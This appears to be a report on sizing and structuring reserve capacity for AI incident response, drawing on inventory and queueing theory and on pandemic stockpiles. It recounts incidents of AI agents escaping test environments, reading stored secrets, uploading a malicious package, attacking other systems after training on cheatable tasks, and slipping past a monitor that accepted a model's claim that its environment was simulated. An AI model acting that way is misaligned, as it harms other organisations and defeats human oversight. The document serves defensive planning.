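If a shortage costs nine times as much as idle reserve, the best reserve is zero whenever the chance of needing any in a given year is below 10%. A reserve for an emergency with a 1% chance each year is worth holding only if being caught without it would cost more than 99 times as much as holding it idle for a year. The case for a reserve against catastrophes therefore depends on a very high shortage cost, and anyone making that case should estimate that cost.

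### Waiting for a busy team

The newsvendor rule treats each period separately, but a standing team faces a stream of incidents, and some will arrive while it is still working on earlier ones.

In the simplest model, one team handles one incident at a time, incidents arrive at random and the time each one takes varies randomly. If the team is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before it starts on a new incident is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of an investigation. If investigations take a week on average, a new incident waits an average of one week when the team is busy half the time, four weeks at 80% and 19 weeks at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% gets 19% more work out of the team but makes the average wait nearly five times as long.

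Waits are longer when incidents arrive in bursts. In a standard approximation, the average wait grows with the square of the variation in the gaps between incidents. If that variation is twice what the simple model assumes, and responders are busy 80% of the time, the average wait rises from the length of 4 investigations to the length of 10. The incidents of summer 2026 came in a burst, so the simple formula probably underestimates waits.

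The safe level of use for a response team depends on the team's size. Hospital planners used a single figure, 85% of beds occupied, but *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* finds that it suits only a pool of about 200 beds. A pool that size turns away about 0.1% of patients at 83% occupancy, 1% at 90% and 3% at 93%. By the same formula, a pool of ten beds at 83% occupancy would turn away more than a quarter of patients. An incident team is much more likely to have ten investigators than 200, so it needs proportionally far more spare capacity.

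### Sharing a reserve

Small teams could hold less reserve in total if they shared it. *Reducing the length of postnatal hospital stay* compares a maternity ward that admits an average of 20 patients a day with one that admits 6. If patients arrive independently, admissions will be at least 50% above average on about 2% of days at the large ward (30 or more patients) and about 15% of days at the small one (9 or more).

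Three developers might each have the same demand as before, averaging 20 analysts with a standard deviation of 10. If each keeps enough analysts to meet its own demand 90% of the time, they need about 98 in total. The saving from a shared pool depends on the correlation between their demands, which is 0 when one developer's demand doesn't help predict another's and 1 when their demands rise and fall together.

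| Arrangement | Average total demand | Standard deviation | Analysts for 90% cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate reserves | 60 | 10 each | 98 |
| One pool, independent emergencies | 60 | 17.3 | 82 |
| One pool, correlation 0.8 | 60 | 27.9 | 96 |

For *n* members with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between each pair, the pool's standard deviation is σ√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)). Pooling saves 16 analysts if the members are independent and two or three if they are strongly correlated. The table slightly understates the benefit of pooling independent members, because the pool covers all three developers 90% of the time, while three separate reserves would all be sufficient at once only 73% of the time.

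Huang, Araz and colleagues (2017), in *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics*, studied how many ventilators Texas should keep in a central store and how many in its eight health regions. Peak demand in the regions had an average correlation of 0.72. Based on their model, they recommended 272 ventilators for a mild pandemic, with only 12 (4.4%) in the central store.

Wastage was part of the reason, along with correlation. Huang and colleagues assumed that a fifth of the centrally held machines would not be used effectively. The central share rose to 13.5% when they cut this wastage to 1%, but only to 7% when they instead lowered the correlation to 0.55. A shared incident team could suffer similar wastage if its members arrived at a company whose systems they had never seen, so joint drills and access arranged in advance may matter as much as the choice of partners.

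### Why AI emergencies may come together

Nobody has measured how strongly AI developers' emergencies are correlated, and the 0.8 in the example is only an illustration. There are good reasons to expect the correlation to be high.

Developers and testers share models and suppliers. The UK AI Security Institute's incident in August also created work for Anthropic, because the model involved was Anthropic's. Any other customer of the testing partner involved in Anthropic's own break-ins would have had reason to search its own records in the same week.

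Developers also call on the same few outside experts. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both turned to METR. For the OpenAI assessment alone, METR (2026) estimates that it used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits, which pay for running a company's models. A plan that lists METR as its outside reviewer is less reliable if three other developers' plans also list METR.

One laboratory's disclosure also creates work for others. Anthropic conducted its own search after OpenAI's admission and urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. This is good practice, but it means a single incident can fully occupy every response team in the industry.

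A pool made up only of large AI developers would therefore save little. Including members whose emergencies come at other times, such as banks or hospital networks with their own security teams, would probably save more. Those teams would need training on AI systems, though, and an attack by AI agents on many sectors at once would occupy them too.

### Heavy tails and unknown probabilities

The examples so far assume that demand follows a bell curve with a known average and spread. Demand in disasters often has a heavy tail, which means that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve implies. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out the best quantity for someone who knows only the average μ and the standard deviation σ and wants to guard against the worst distribution that fits them. Unless the critical ratio *F* is low, the answer is

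μ + (σ/2) × (2*F* − 1)/√(*F*(1 − *F*)).

Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) show in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* that this quantity is also the right one for a particular heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. The table shows the results of both methods for the developer with an average demand of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Shortage cost : idle cost | Critical ratio | Reserve, bell curve | Reserve, Scarf's formula |
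|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 33 | 33 |
| 19 : 1 | 95% | 36 | 41 |
| 99 : 1 | 99% | 43 | 69 |
| 999 : 1 | 99.9% | 51 | 178 |

The shape of the distribution hardly matters at a ratio of 9 to 1, but at 999 to 1 a planner who assumed a bell curve would hold less than a third of what Scarf's formula recommends. When Das and colleagues mixed a little heavy-tailed demand into an ordinary distribution in numerical experiments, the cautious quantity did better at high critical ratios than the one suited to the original distribution. Planners who worry most about catastrophe therefore have the most reason to distrust the bell curve.

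Scarf's formula still needs an average and a standard deviation, and a handful of incidents gives poor estimates of both. In the Texas study, the choice of which pandemic to prepare for mattered more than any refinement of the formula would have. With the same tolerance for shortages, the recommended stock was 272 ventilators for a mild pandemic, 1,172 for a moderate one and 15,697 for a severe one. Hospitals in Texas held about 3,730 in 2009, which was more than enough for a mild or moderate pandemic but far too few for a severe one.

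Minimax regret is a way to choose a reserve when the planner knows only the range of possible need. Regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision in hindsight, and the planner picks the reserve whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* applied this to the newsvendor problem in search of answers that are "robust but not conservative". Suppose an emergency could need anywhere from 10 to 60 analysts, and each idle analyst costs 1 unit while each missing one costs 9. The best reserve by this rule is 55 analysts, 90% of the way up the range. If only 10 are needed, 45 sit idle at a total cost of 45. If 60 are needed, the reserve is 5 short at a cost of 9 each, which is also 45.

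This approach avoids probabilities, but its result depends heavily on the top of the range. If the highest plausible need were 110 analysts instead of 60, the recommended reserve would rise from 55 to 100. Hssaine and Sinclair show that no decision can keep the regret finite without some upper limit. For AI incidents, that limit is very uncertain. Anthropic's search of its records grew more than 3,000-fold between July and September, and a planner who estimated the highest plausible search size in July would almost certainly have guessed too low.

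Past records can also mislead. If ten analysts worked at full capacity on an incident that needed 25, the staffing record shows only ten. Hssaine and Sinclair prove that collecting more such data does not help. Planners can determine the right reserve size from these records only if the largest past reserve met the need often enough, which at a 9 to 1 ratio means at least 90% of the time.

When past staffing was too small to show how many people were needed, a formula gives the best compromise between holding too few and too many. Suppose a company has never had more than 20 analysts, needed fewer than 20 in 60% of its emergencies, and cannot imagine needing more than 100. Under the formula, it should hold 80. If it took its staffing records at face value, it would wrongly conclude that it had never needed more than 20.

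*The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) considers the harder case in which past stocking decisions may have been based on signs of coming demand that the records omit. A developer that brings in extra staff before its riskiest tests creates records of this kind. Response teams could help by recording what they needed but didn't have, as well as what they used.

### Sizing from a response time

A planner who cannot get agreement on the cost of a shortage may find it easier to get agreement on a deadline. The required capacity is then the amount of work divided by the time allowed. If one machine takes 30 seconds to review a transcript, searching 141,006 of them in a day takes about 49 machines. Reviewing the 9.2 million that Anthropic's wider search flagged would take nearly 3,200 for the same deadline. (The 30 seconds is an assumption, and a planner should measure the real figure before an emergency.)

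For a stream of incidents, planners can decide how much reserve to hold by limiting the share of incidents that have to wait. *A modelling tool for capacity planning in acute and community stroke services* calculated this share for a hospital whose acute stroke unit had nine patients on average. With nine beds, about one patient in five would face a delay, and each extra bed would reduce that share by less than the one before. Twelve beds would cut it to one in 16, and 14 beds, about 56% more than the average need, to one in 50.

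The same standard is very demanding for a small incident team. In the simple queueing model, the chance that a new incident has to wait equals the share of time the team is busy. For no more than one incident in 50 to wait, a single team would have to be free 98% of the time. Three teams sharing one queue could each be busy about 18% of the time and still meet the standard. Each would still be free most of the time, which helps explain why a reserve needs other useful work that it can drop.

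The deadline should depend on how fast harm can grow, so stopping live agents and searching old transcripts need separate deadlines. Setting a deadline still means deciding that responding a few hours sooner is worth the money. But engineers and officials can debate response times using some evidence, and a deadline is probably the best starting point for most developers. They can then use the newsvendor rule to check whether the resulting reserve implies a reasonable shortage cost.

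### Prevention or reserve

Any money spent on reserve capacity could go into preventing incidents instead. Anthropic traced the break-ins it found in July to a misconfigured test environment, and checking that environment's connection would surely have cost less than the weeks of investigation and paused work that followed.

Prevention also makes an existing reserve more effective. If better controls cut the number of incidents by a quarter, the same team goes from being busy 80% of the time to 60%, and the average wait falls from the length of 4 investigations to the length of 1.5.

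A hypothetical example shows how prevention reduces the value of a reserve. A developer faces a 20% chance each year of an incident that would cost $100 million. For $2 million it can improve its sandboxes and halve that chance, which saves an average of $10 million a year. For another $2 million it can hold a reserve that cuts the damage from an incident by 40%. The reserve would save an average of $8 million a year without the sandbox improvements and $4 million with them. Since $4 million is still twice what the reserve costs, the developer should improve the sandboxes first and then add the reserve. If prevention lowered the chance of an incident to 4%, however, the reserve would save only $1.6 million and would not be worth buying.

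The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can know that the chance has fallen that far. Prevention works best against causes that somebody has thought of. In July, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a flaw that nobody had known about. A developer that has fixed every weakness it knows of has good evidence that those failures are now less likely, but much weaker evidence about failures it hasn't foreseen, which are the ones a reserve is for.

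The budgets for prevention and response also overlap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how frontier AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, describes response capacity as "also a preventive control". Poor inventories of AI systems and unclear lines of authority slow down a response and make it easier for an attacker to get in and spread. Keeping an accurate inventory and settling who may shut down a test therefore help with both, and should be funded early. Cheap fixes for known weaknesses should also be funded early. After that, each further dollar spent on prevention achieves less, and a developer with no reserve would usually do better to start one than to add another layer to its sandbox.

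## What pandemic stockpiles show about the form of a reserve

A developer or government starting a reserve has to choose what form it should take. Public health agencies have tried three forms. They have stored finished goods, such as masks. They have paid for standby capacity, the maintained ability to make or do something on demand, such as a vaccine factory kept ready for a pandemic. They have signed contracts that oblige suppliers to deliver once an emergency begins. Each form has worked in at least one outbreak and failed badly in another. The last column of the table is an inference from health to AI.

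| Form | Pandemic example | Main cost in normal times | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored goods | Masks in a warehouse | Buying stock and replacing what expires | A saved checkpoint; a tested forensic tool |
| Standby capacity | A vaccine factory; a laboratory network | Upkeep, staff and inspections | Trained staff and machines whose normal work can wait |
| Contracts to supply on demand | Suppliers who promise masks when called | Checks on suppliers | A forensic firm on retainer |

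### Stored goods

The US government has kept a store of emergency medicines, now called the Strategic National Stockpile, since 1999. ASPR, the agency that runs it, lists past deliveries in *Stockpile Responses*. Supplies reached New York within seven hours on 11 September 2001, antiviral drugs reached 62 areas in seven days in 2009, and more than a million vials of vaccine went out during the mpox outbreak that began in 2022. An agency's list of its own successes is selective. In these cases, the country knew which product it needed and already had some. The mpox vaccine also protects against smallpox, which the government had long prepared for, so a specific product can sometimes help against a related threat.

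In 2006 the government bought the stockpile's 104 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. It released 75% of them, about 78 million, in the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*, a peer-reviewed 2017 article by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues. The article cites an estimate that health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion respirators in a severe influenza pandemic. Even the original stock would have covered only 3% to 6% of that.

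When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile shipped about 12 million respirators, or 0.3% to 0.7% of the same estimate. That figure comes from *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The auditors had little complaint about the shipping. Staff followed their procedures and sent out 90% of the relevant stock in three shipments between 11 and 24 March 2020, but they had very little to send.

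The auditors blamed the shortage partly on a budget that stayed fairly flat while the stockpile's duties grew. Every new drug added storage and replacement costs, so planners spent the money on products that nobody sells commercially, such as anthrax treatments, and bought fewer masks. This rule is sensible when one city has an emergency and can still buy masks on the market, but in a pandemic every hospital tries to buy them at once. The annual reviews that should have caught the mistake had also lapsed. The last one before Covid-19 covered the 2016 stock, and the group responsible for them did not meet from 2018 to 2020.

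Stored machines need maintenance as well as replacement. The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that 2,109 federal ventilators, more than one in six, were unavailable on 1 April 2020. That number comes from the health department's reply to the newspaper, not from an audit. The maintenance contract had expired the previous summer, and a dispute over the next contract stopped the work until late January. According to ASPR's *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance*, the agency now has every ventilator serviced yearly, although the manufacturer recommends servicing every two years.

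Britain's stockpile had a wider range of problems. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) describes a stockpile designed to last 15 weeks, the expected length of one influenza wave, and to protect hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. But the first wave of Covid-19 lasted about six months, people without symptoms spread the virus, and care homes, which the plan expected to buy their own equipment, also needed protection. The inquiry's first report, *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024), had already concluded that it was wrong to focus so heavily on one type and scale of influenza pandemic.

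The stockpile would have fallen short against influenza too. In October 2019 England held 22% of its target for aprons and 24% for gloves. It had 3.8 million masks in January 2020, but officials expected only 34% of them to be in date and usable by April. Wales had no in-date masks of the most protective grade. The health secretary, who had previously heard that Britain's preparations led the world, asked for details in February 2020.

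The delay in buying gowns shows how slowly the system made decisions. Expert advisers recommended buying 20 million in June 2019, the oversight board discussed the idea in October, and buying began in February 2020. On 21 April, the central stock of gowns covered 3% of one day's estimated need, according to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020).

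### Standby capacity

Nobody can stockpile tests for a disease that doesn't exist yet, and Hallett says the same of testing equipment in general, because different pathogens need different materials. A laboratory network can adapt, and South Korea used one to expand testing quickly during its 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease. Laboratories also need a regulator that can approve a new test fast. A British exercise in 2016 recommended a briefing paper on the South Korean response, but nobody completed the paper. Britain entered 2020 without a plan for testing the whole population.

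The United States did have standby factories. In 2012 it began a programme to keep several plants ready to make vaccines in a pandemic, including Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore. In 2020 the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract (Eglovitch, 2021, *Legislators blast Emergent officials at House hearing*). The plant then made vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, but much of its output was unusable.

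Emergent's cross-contamination of doses became known in March 2021. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) counted 525 million destroyed or rejected doses, including 135 million that the plant made months after that, between August 2021 and February 2022. According to Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report*, AstraZeneca had sent a team to the plant in November 2020 and later named poor cleaning as part of the cause.

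Congressional investigators found that Emergent's senior executives had heard for years that the company's quality systems were deficient, according to AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*. Emergent received $330 million before the government ended the contract. A factory can evidently have a contract, a building and equipment and still be unable to do the job. Unless regular production and inspection reveal the problem earlier, the customer discovers it during the emergency.

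Standby capacity also contributed to a major success of the pandemic, the rapid development of vaccines. Some vaccine makers already had platforms, which are production methods they could adapt to a new virus by changing the genetic sequence. The US government then paid for manufacturing while trials were still running, with the aim, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2020), of speeding up the traditional timeline. The government risked losing the money and throwing away the doses if a vaccine failed, in return for having the first doses months earlier if it worked. In the spring of 2020, The New York Times reported that a vaccine would probably take another 12 to 18 months. The first US authorisation came that December, about nine months after the first human trial began.

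The government had backed several vaccines made in different places, so Emergent's failure did not stop the vaccination campaign. If, for illustration, each of three standby plants had a 70% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Each plant would have to be large enough to be useful on its own. The chance would be lower if the plants depended on the same supplier, because they would be more likely to fail together.

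### Contracts to supply on demand

Contracts are the cheapest form to hold, since the supplier keeps the goods or the means of making them. A looser version of this arrangement worked in the United States during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Within two weeks of new federal advice on protective equipment, manufacturers reported orders at 10 to 200 times the normal level, but few American hospitals had an Ebola patient. When a hospital reported a suspected case and needed more equipment, officials and suppliers redirected stock to it. Patel and colleagues warned that this might not work in a more widespread emergency.

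In 2020, Britain had "just-in-time" contracts to refill its stockpile, and officials had checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver. They activated the contracts on 31 January, but the suppliers failed to deliver as global demand rose and countries restricted exports. Hallett found that nobody had prepared a backup. She still calls such contracts a sensible part of planning, as long as they are not the only part.

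The United States signed its first large contracts for protective equipment on 21 March 2020, according to *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The initial contracts covered 598 million respirators, but less than 2% arrived in May, the first month of deliveries. One manufacturer had been offering to increase production since January. The government proposed a one-year contract in May, but the company turned it down as too short.

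The six-monthly checks in Britain probably gave false comfort, because a supplier can honestly say that it could serve any one customer. Suppose a firm can spare ten investigators and has promised ten to each of five AI developers. It cannot keep its promises if two of them call at once. A developer negotiating a retainer should therefore ask how many other clients hold the same promise, and pay extra for people the firm will not offer to anyone else, which amounts to paying for standby capacity. Britain is considering something similar, contracts that would require suppliers to hold raw materials and give the health department priority.

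Buying late was also expensive. The UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, and Hallett puts the waste at almost £10 billion. According to auditors, England's health department at one stage had 3.9 billion more items than it needed and was paying £7 million a month to store them (Civil Service World's *DHSC may not achieve value for money on 176 PPE contracts*). American officials ordered about 198,000 ventilators for nearly $2.9 billion in the spring of 2020 (HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*). By September they were cancelling 38,000 of them (Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020)). Some of this waste was a reasonable price for insurance when nobody knew how many patients would need help. But officials with working stockpiles could have waited for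 better information before placing such large orders.

### Five ways a reserve fails, and their AI counterparts

These findings come mostly from one pandemic in two rich countries, and the investigators knew how the pandemic had turned out. The findings are good evidence of how reserves fail, but weaker evidence of how often they fail. Everything below about AI is inference.

Both countries prepared too narrowly, mainly for influenza. American planners made no provision for diagnostic tests because they expected to recognise patients by their symptoms. Anthropic's July search for break-ins was similarly narrow and missed agents filling in public forms. This part of the comparison holds well, since people in any field tend to prepare for the emergency they can picture. But AI hardware is far more flexible than medical equipment, and a chip used to train a model can often be switched to reviewing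 transcripts the same day. AI planners can therefore keep more of their reserve general, and should be most suspicious of the parts they have built around the last incident, such as its monitors.

Most protective equipment has a shelf life of about five years. If a stock of *S* items lasts *T* years, its holder has to replace *S*/*T* items a year to maintain it. For 104 million respirators, that is about 21 million a year. An AI tool may age much faster. If a forensic script or a containment test lasts six months (a guess, and it will vary by tool) before new models and software make it outdated, a developer has to renew it twice a year, ten times as often as a mask. A mask also has an expiry date, whereas an outdated monitor keeps running and shows no sign of a problem. It is probably better to retest tools when the model or the software around it changes than on a fixed schedule.

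Hospitals can avoid much of this waste by using the oldest stock in normal work and replacing it with new stock. Britain plans to do more of this. In the American case, the 21 million respirators due for replacement each year would have been only about 1.4% of routine annual production, so it should have been possible to find a use for them. AI developers can likewise use their emergency tools in routine work. If the system that would search transcripts in an emergency also reviews ordinary test runs every day, its users will notice when it stops working.

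Hospitals used up 78 million stockpiled respirators in 2009, and these were not replaced. This comparison is weakest for software, since a developer can copy a forensic tool to a thousand machines and still have it. Secret test questions are an exception, because they lose much of their value if they leak into a model's training data. Staff and money do run out. After a long investigation, staff need rest, managers want them back on their usual projects, and the emergency budget may be empty. A developer could easily finish one incident with good new tools but no staff free to use them in the next.

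Although the problem was known after 2020, the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still short of supplies in December 2024, June 2025 and September 2025. Hallett recommends sending yearly inspection reports to ministers, publishing those reports, and fixing any faults within three months. An AI developer could adopt the same rules, with its board in place of the ministers. This would require a modest amount of paperwork and make it harder to neglect the reserve unnoticed.

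Britain held several pandemic exercises, but none properly tested emergency buying or distribution. In one, held in 2016, the means of obtaining critical care equipment such as ventilators were even described as "robust". The same problem arises in AI when a tool or supplier looks suitable but has never been tested. Hugging Face discovered during its July break-in that commercial models would not process the attack log. A trial with an old log would have revealed this in an afternoon. Drills should generally be easier for AI than for health, because a developer can rehearse on a copy of its systems and there is no equivalent for delivering masks across a country. It is hard to make the copy realistic enough, particularly for practising how to contain an agent that looks for ways out.

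Some pandemic stockpiles were hard to deliver to the places that needed them. England kept its pandemic stock in a single warehouse in Merseyside that one senior health official called "effectively a deep-freeze". Workers had to retrieve whole pallets, move them to distribution centres and break them down into smaller packages. The operation eventually served about 58,000 places. In the United States, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* found that state and local authorities were unsure how to request supplies and from whom.

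A software reserve depends on access in the way that a physical stockpile depends on transport. A forensic tool is useless if it sits on the network that the attackers control, or if the only person with the password is asleep. Outside investigators also need permission to see confidential transcripts, which took Anthropic and METR weeks to arrange. An organisation should count something as part of its reserve only if a named person can get at it during an incident.

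A shared reserve also needs a rule for who gets what. In March 2020 American officials distributed masks by population. New Jersey, with a surge of cases, received less than 5% of the respirators it had asked for. Wyoming got more than ten times its request, and North Dakota, which had asked for nothing, got over 73,000. Officials switched to allocation by need on the day they sent out the last of the states' supply, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. A pool of AI investigators split equally among members would also ignore need. Members would do better to agree in advance that responding to live agents on an outsider's systems takes priority over searching old records.

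### Weeks to prepare or hours to respond

Pandemics and AI incidents differ most in speed. The first wave of Covid-19 lasted long enough for governments to find new suppliers and for factories to change what they made. On 19 July OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets within hours of the alert. Help that arrived a week later could not stop that, but it could still contribute to the investigation.

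An organisation needs to hold at least its daily requirement multiplied by the number of days it must manage before outside help arrives. Britain's stockpile fell far short of this. Officials calculated on 19 March 2020 that England's aprons would run out in less than two weeks, and before the pandemic, buying a new item for the stockpile had typically taken 12 months.

Suppose an AI incident needs 20 analysts from the first day, and a forensic firm can send them after five days. Until then, the developer has to supply 100 analyst-days of work from its own staff. A contract that brings the firm in after two days cuts this to 40. The contract reduces the reserve the developer needs to hold, but some must still be available at the start.

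Each form therefore suits a different part of an AI reserve. The means of stopping a live agent should be ready for immediate use, like stored goods. Capacity to read records can stay on standby, and contracts suit experts with rare skills, such as the cryptographers needed in December.

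## Computing power and model access for rapid evaluation

An organisation needs to estimate how much computing a response takes before it sets aside standby capacity for reading records. In 2026 responders used computers to search transcripts, reproduce what a model had done, compare versions of it, test fixes and train new models. Searching covered the most material, with OpenAI studying millions of past runs after the Hugging Face break-in. The other jobs involve fewer transcripts but can take longer.

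### What responders compute

Responders can reproduce a behaviour by rerunning the model from partway through an old transcript. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry during a test. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Estimating each rate takes many reruns, and for the longer reruns another Claude model had to simulate the replies of outside systems.

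Anthropic also compared models in a simulated copy of the test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Measuring a rate of 30% to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 runs (at 95% confidence). The runs in Anthropic's real incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. With enough machines, all 320 runs can happen at once, but if the behaviour only appears after ten hours, extra chips won't shorten the wait. Restarting from a midpoint is quicker, though Anthropic warns that a model may then misbehave partly because the earlier transcript already contains misbehaviour.

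The more a fix reduces a model's failure rate, the more runs it takes to confirm. If a model behaves well in all of *n* runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. After its incident, OpenAI wrote a new evaluation and found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

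Retraining a model can test a suspected cause of an incident. Anthropic suspected that training tasks on which models could cheat had contributed to its incidents, so it trained a separate model on 80 such environments. Anthropic reports that in simulations this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and that neither the same model before this training nor several public models did anything as severe. Retraining is probably the hardest job to do on borrowed machines, because it needs closely linked chips and the developer's own training code.

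### The cost of searching 141,006 transcripts

Anthropic supplied the number of transcripts in this example, and the other inputs are assumptions. Each transcript contains 100,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). A model reads the transcripts at $3 per million tokens and flags 1% of them. A person then spends half an hour checking each flagged transcript.

The whole set contains 14.1 billion tokens and costs about $42,000 to process. The model has to process about 163,000 tokens a second to finish in a day. It flags 1,410 transcripts, and checking them takes 705 hours of work, which is two eight-hour days for 44 people.

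| Case | Reading cost | Tokens per second to finish in a day | Hours of human review | People needed for two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $42,000 | 163,000 | 705 | 44 |
| Transcripts ten times longer | $423,000 | 1.6 million | 705 or more | 44 or more |
| 5% flagged | $42,000 | 163,000 | 3,525 | 220 |
| Both | $423,000 | 1.6 million | 3,525 or more | 220 or more |

In the basic example, a developer would run short of reviewers before it ran short of computing power. A large developer can easily spend $42,000 on computing, but it will struggle to find 44 qualified reviewers by the next morning. At $100 an hour, their time would also cost more than the machines. The work is tedious because, if six runs are bad, as in July, a reviewer would look at 235 flagged transcripts for each real problem found. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, people sometimes dismissed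 correct warnings as false alarms.

Companies that sell access to models cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute, and with longer transcripts this cap can limit how fast a review goes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outside review of OpenAI's incident by METR and Redwood Research, which started with a cap of 40 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the basic search would take about six hours and the longer one 59. OpenAI later raised the cap to 180 million and then to 400 million. At 400 million, the longer search would also take about six hours. The investigators called these limits unusually high, so other customers shouldn't expect to get them.

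Their $400,000 of credits, spread over roughly 1,300 transcripts, comes to about $300 each, compared with 30 cents in the example. Many of their transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and some of the money went on experiments and on 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. Even so, finding suspicious transcripts is evidently much cheaper than understanding them. At $300 each, closely studying the 1,410 flagged transcripts would cost about ten times as much as the search that found them.

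A cheap filter makes the largest searches affordable. At the assumed length and price, having a model read all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would cost $144 million, while having it read only the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged would cost $2.8 million. But a filter finds only what its designer thought to look for. OpenAI initially gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, chosen because they showed signs of intrusion. A plain search for the name of the agents' message board later brought the total to about 1,300.

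AI reviewers also make mistakes that a second reading by the same model may repeat. Wijk and colleagues found that their AI reviewers overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Similarly, an Anthropic monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A second pass with a different model would add about $42,000 to the cost of the basic search, if the two models were priced the same, and seems well worth it. Responders should also mix in some transcripts they already know are bad, to see how many the reviewer catches.

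### Ways of holding the capacity

If a server with eight chips reads 20,000 tokens a second (another assumption), the basic search needs nine servers, or 72 chips. A reserve of 100 chips would leave 28 for reruns. The table shows the cost of this reserve for a ten-day emergency, at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. Rental prices change often, so a planner should replace the $3 with a current quote.

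| Form | Cost in a quiet year | Time until available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | $2.6 million | Minutes | Constant temptation to use them for something else |
| Interruptible work | Close to nothing, then $72,000 of delayed work per emergency | Minutes to hours | Somebody has to order the interruption |
| Reserved cloud capacity | Up to $2.6 million, less discounts and the value of other work done on it | Minutes to hours | The provider may object to malicious code |
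| Public research computers | Little or nothing for the user | Up to four months by an ordinary route | Rules designed for open research |
| Priority clause | A fee | Whatever the contract promises | Other customers may hold the same promise |

For a developer that already runs thousands of chips, interruptible work is clearly the best form of reserve. In this technique, which supercomputing centres call pre-emption, an urgent job displaces a running one, which must first save its state so that it can resume later. If running jobs save their state every hour, a sudden interruption destroys half an hour of work on average, worth $150 across 100 chips. Displaced jobs lose more time waiting to resume. A developer should therefore decide in advance which projects to pause, and occasionally interrupt one to check that it restarts.

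A smaller company has less computing work it can pause to free up chips, so it may prefer a cloud contract. The contract should state how many chips the provider will supply and within how many hours, and should allow the customer to analyse malicious code on them. Discounted capacity that the provider can take back at any time is fine for ordinary work but a poor reserve, since the provider is most likely to reclaim it when many customers want chips at once. A clause giving the customer priority can also fail when demand is that high.

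Public research computers have proved useful in one emergency, the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 the US government, IBM and others formed a consortium in a week to lend supercomputers to researchers studying the disease. Within a year, 43 members had provided 600 petaflops (600 million billion calculations a second) for more than 90 projects, according to Route Fifty (2021). IBM's head of research said no money or contracts had changed hands. A presentation on the consortium's lessons, NSF's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, recommends setting up a permanent process for reviewing requests and having data, software and sharing agreements in place before an emergency.

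The consortium supported only open, publishable work. This is a serious obstacle for AI incidents because transcripts can contain stolen passwords, working attack code and a developer's trade secrets. Borrowed computers also have other users, and OODA Loop, a technology analysis site, lists delays to other science projects among the drawbacks of diverting the machines.

NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed turning the consortium into a permanent US reserve that the government could activate in a crisis. Cohen and Patel's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2024) described an exercise based on the proposal. For AI incidents, such a reserve would need sealed machines and staff with clearance as well as donated computing time.

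Europe's ordinary procedure for granting supercomputer time is too slow for an incident. Under the call described in LUMI's *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers*, successful applicants can wait up to four months after a cut-off date for access, which then lasts a year. In an emergency, the access policy lets the governing board grant a small share of time without a call. Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center's *Urgent Computing Policy recommendations whitepaper* (2024) proposes a protocol for urgent access to the largest machines and discusses how to finance it. An agency that may need emergency access should apply for standing permission now, while it can still wait months.

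### Who can use the machines that a pause frees

A large developer that pauses training, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the summer, should rarely be short of computing power, because the pause can free more chips than a search needs. Not all of the freed machines are usable straight away. OpenAI, for example, had to rebuild a compromised cluster and initially blocked outbound network access for its research workloads.

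A pause helps the company whose server the agents broke into, or a government that wants to reach its own conclusions, only if the developer shares access. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues free credits and higher limits, but they did not get the highest limit until their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, more than two weeks after they had started.

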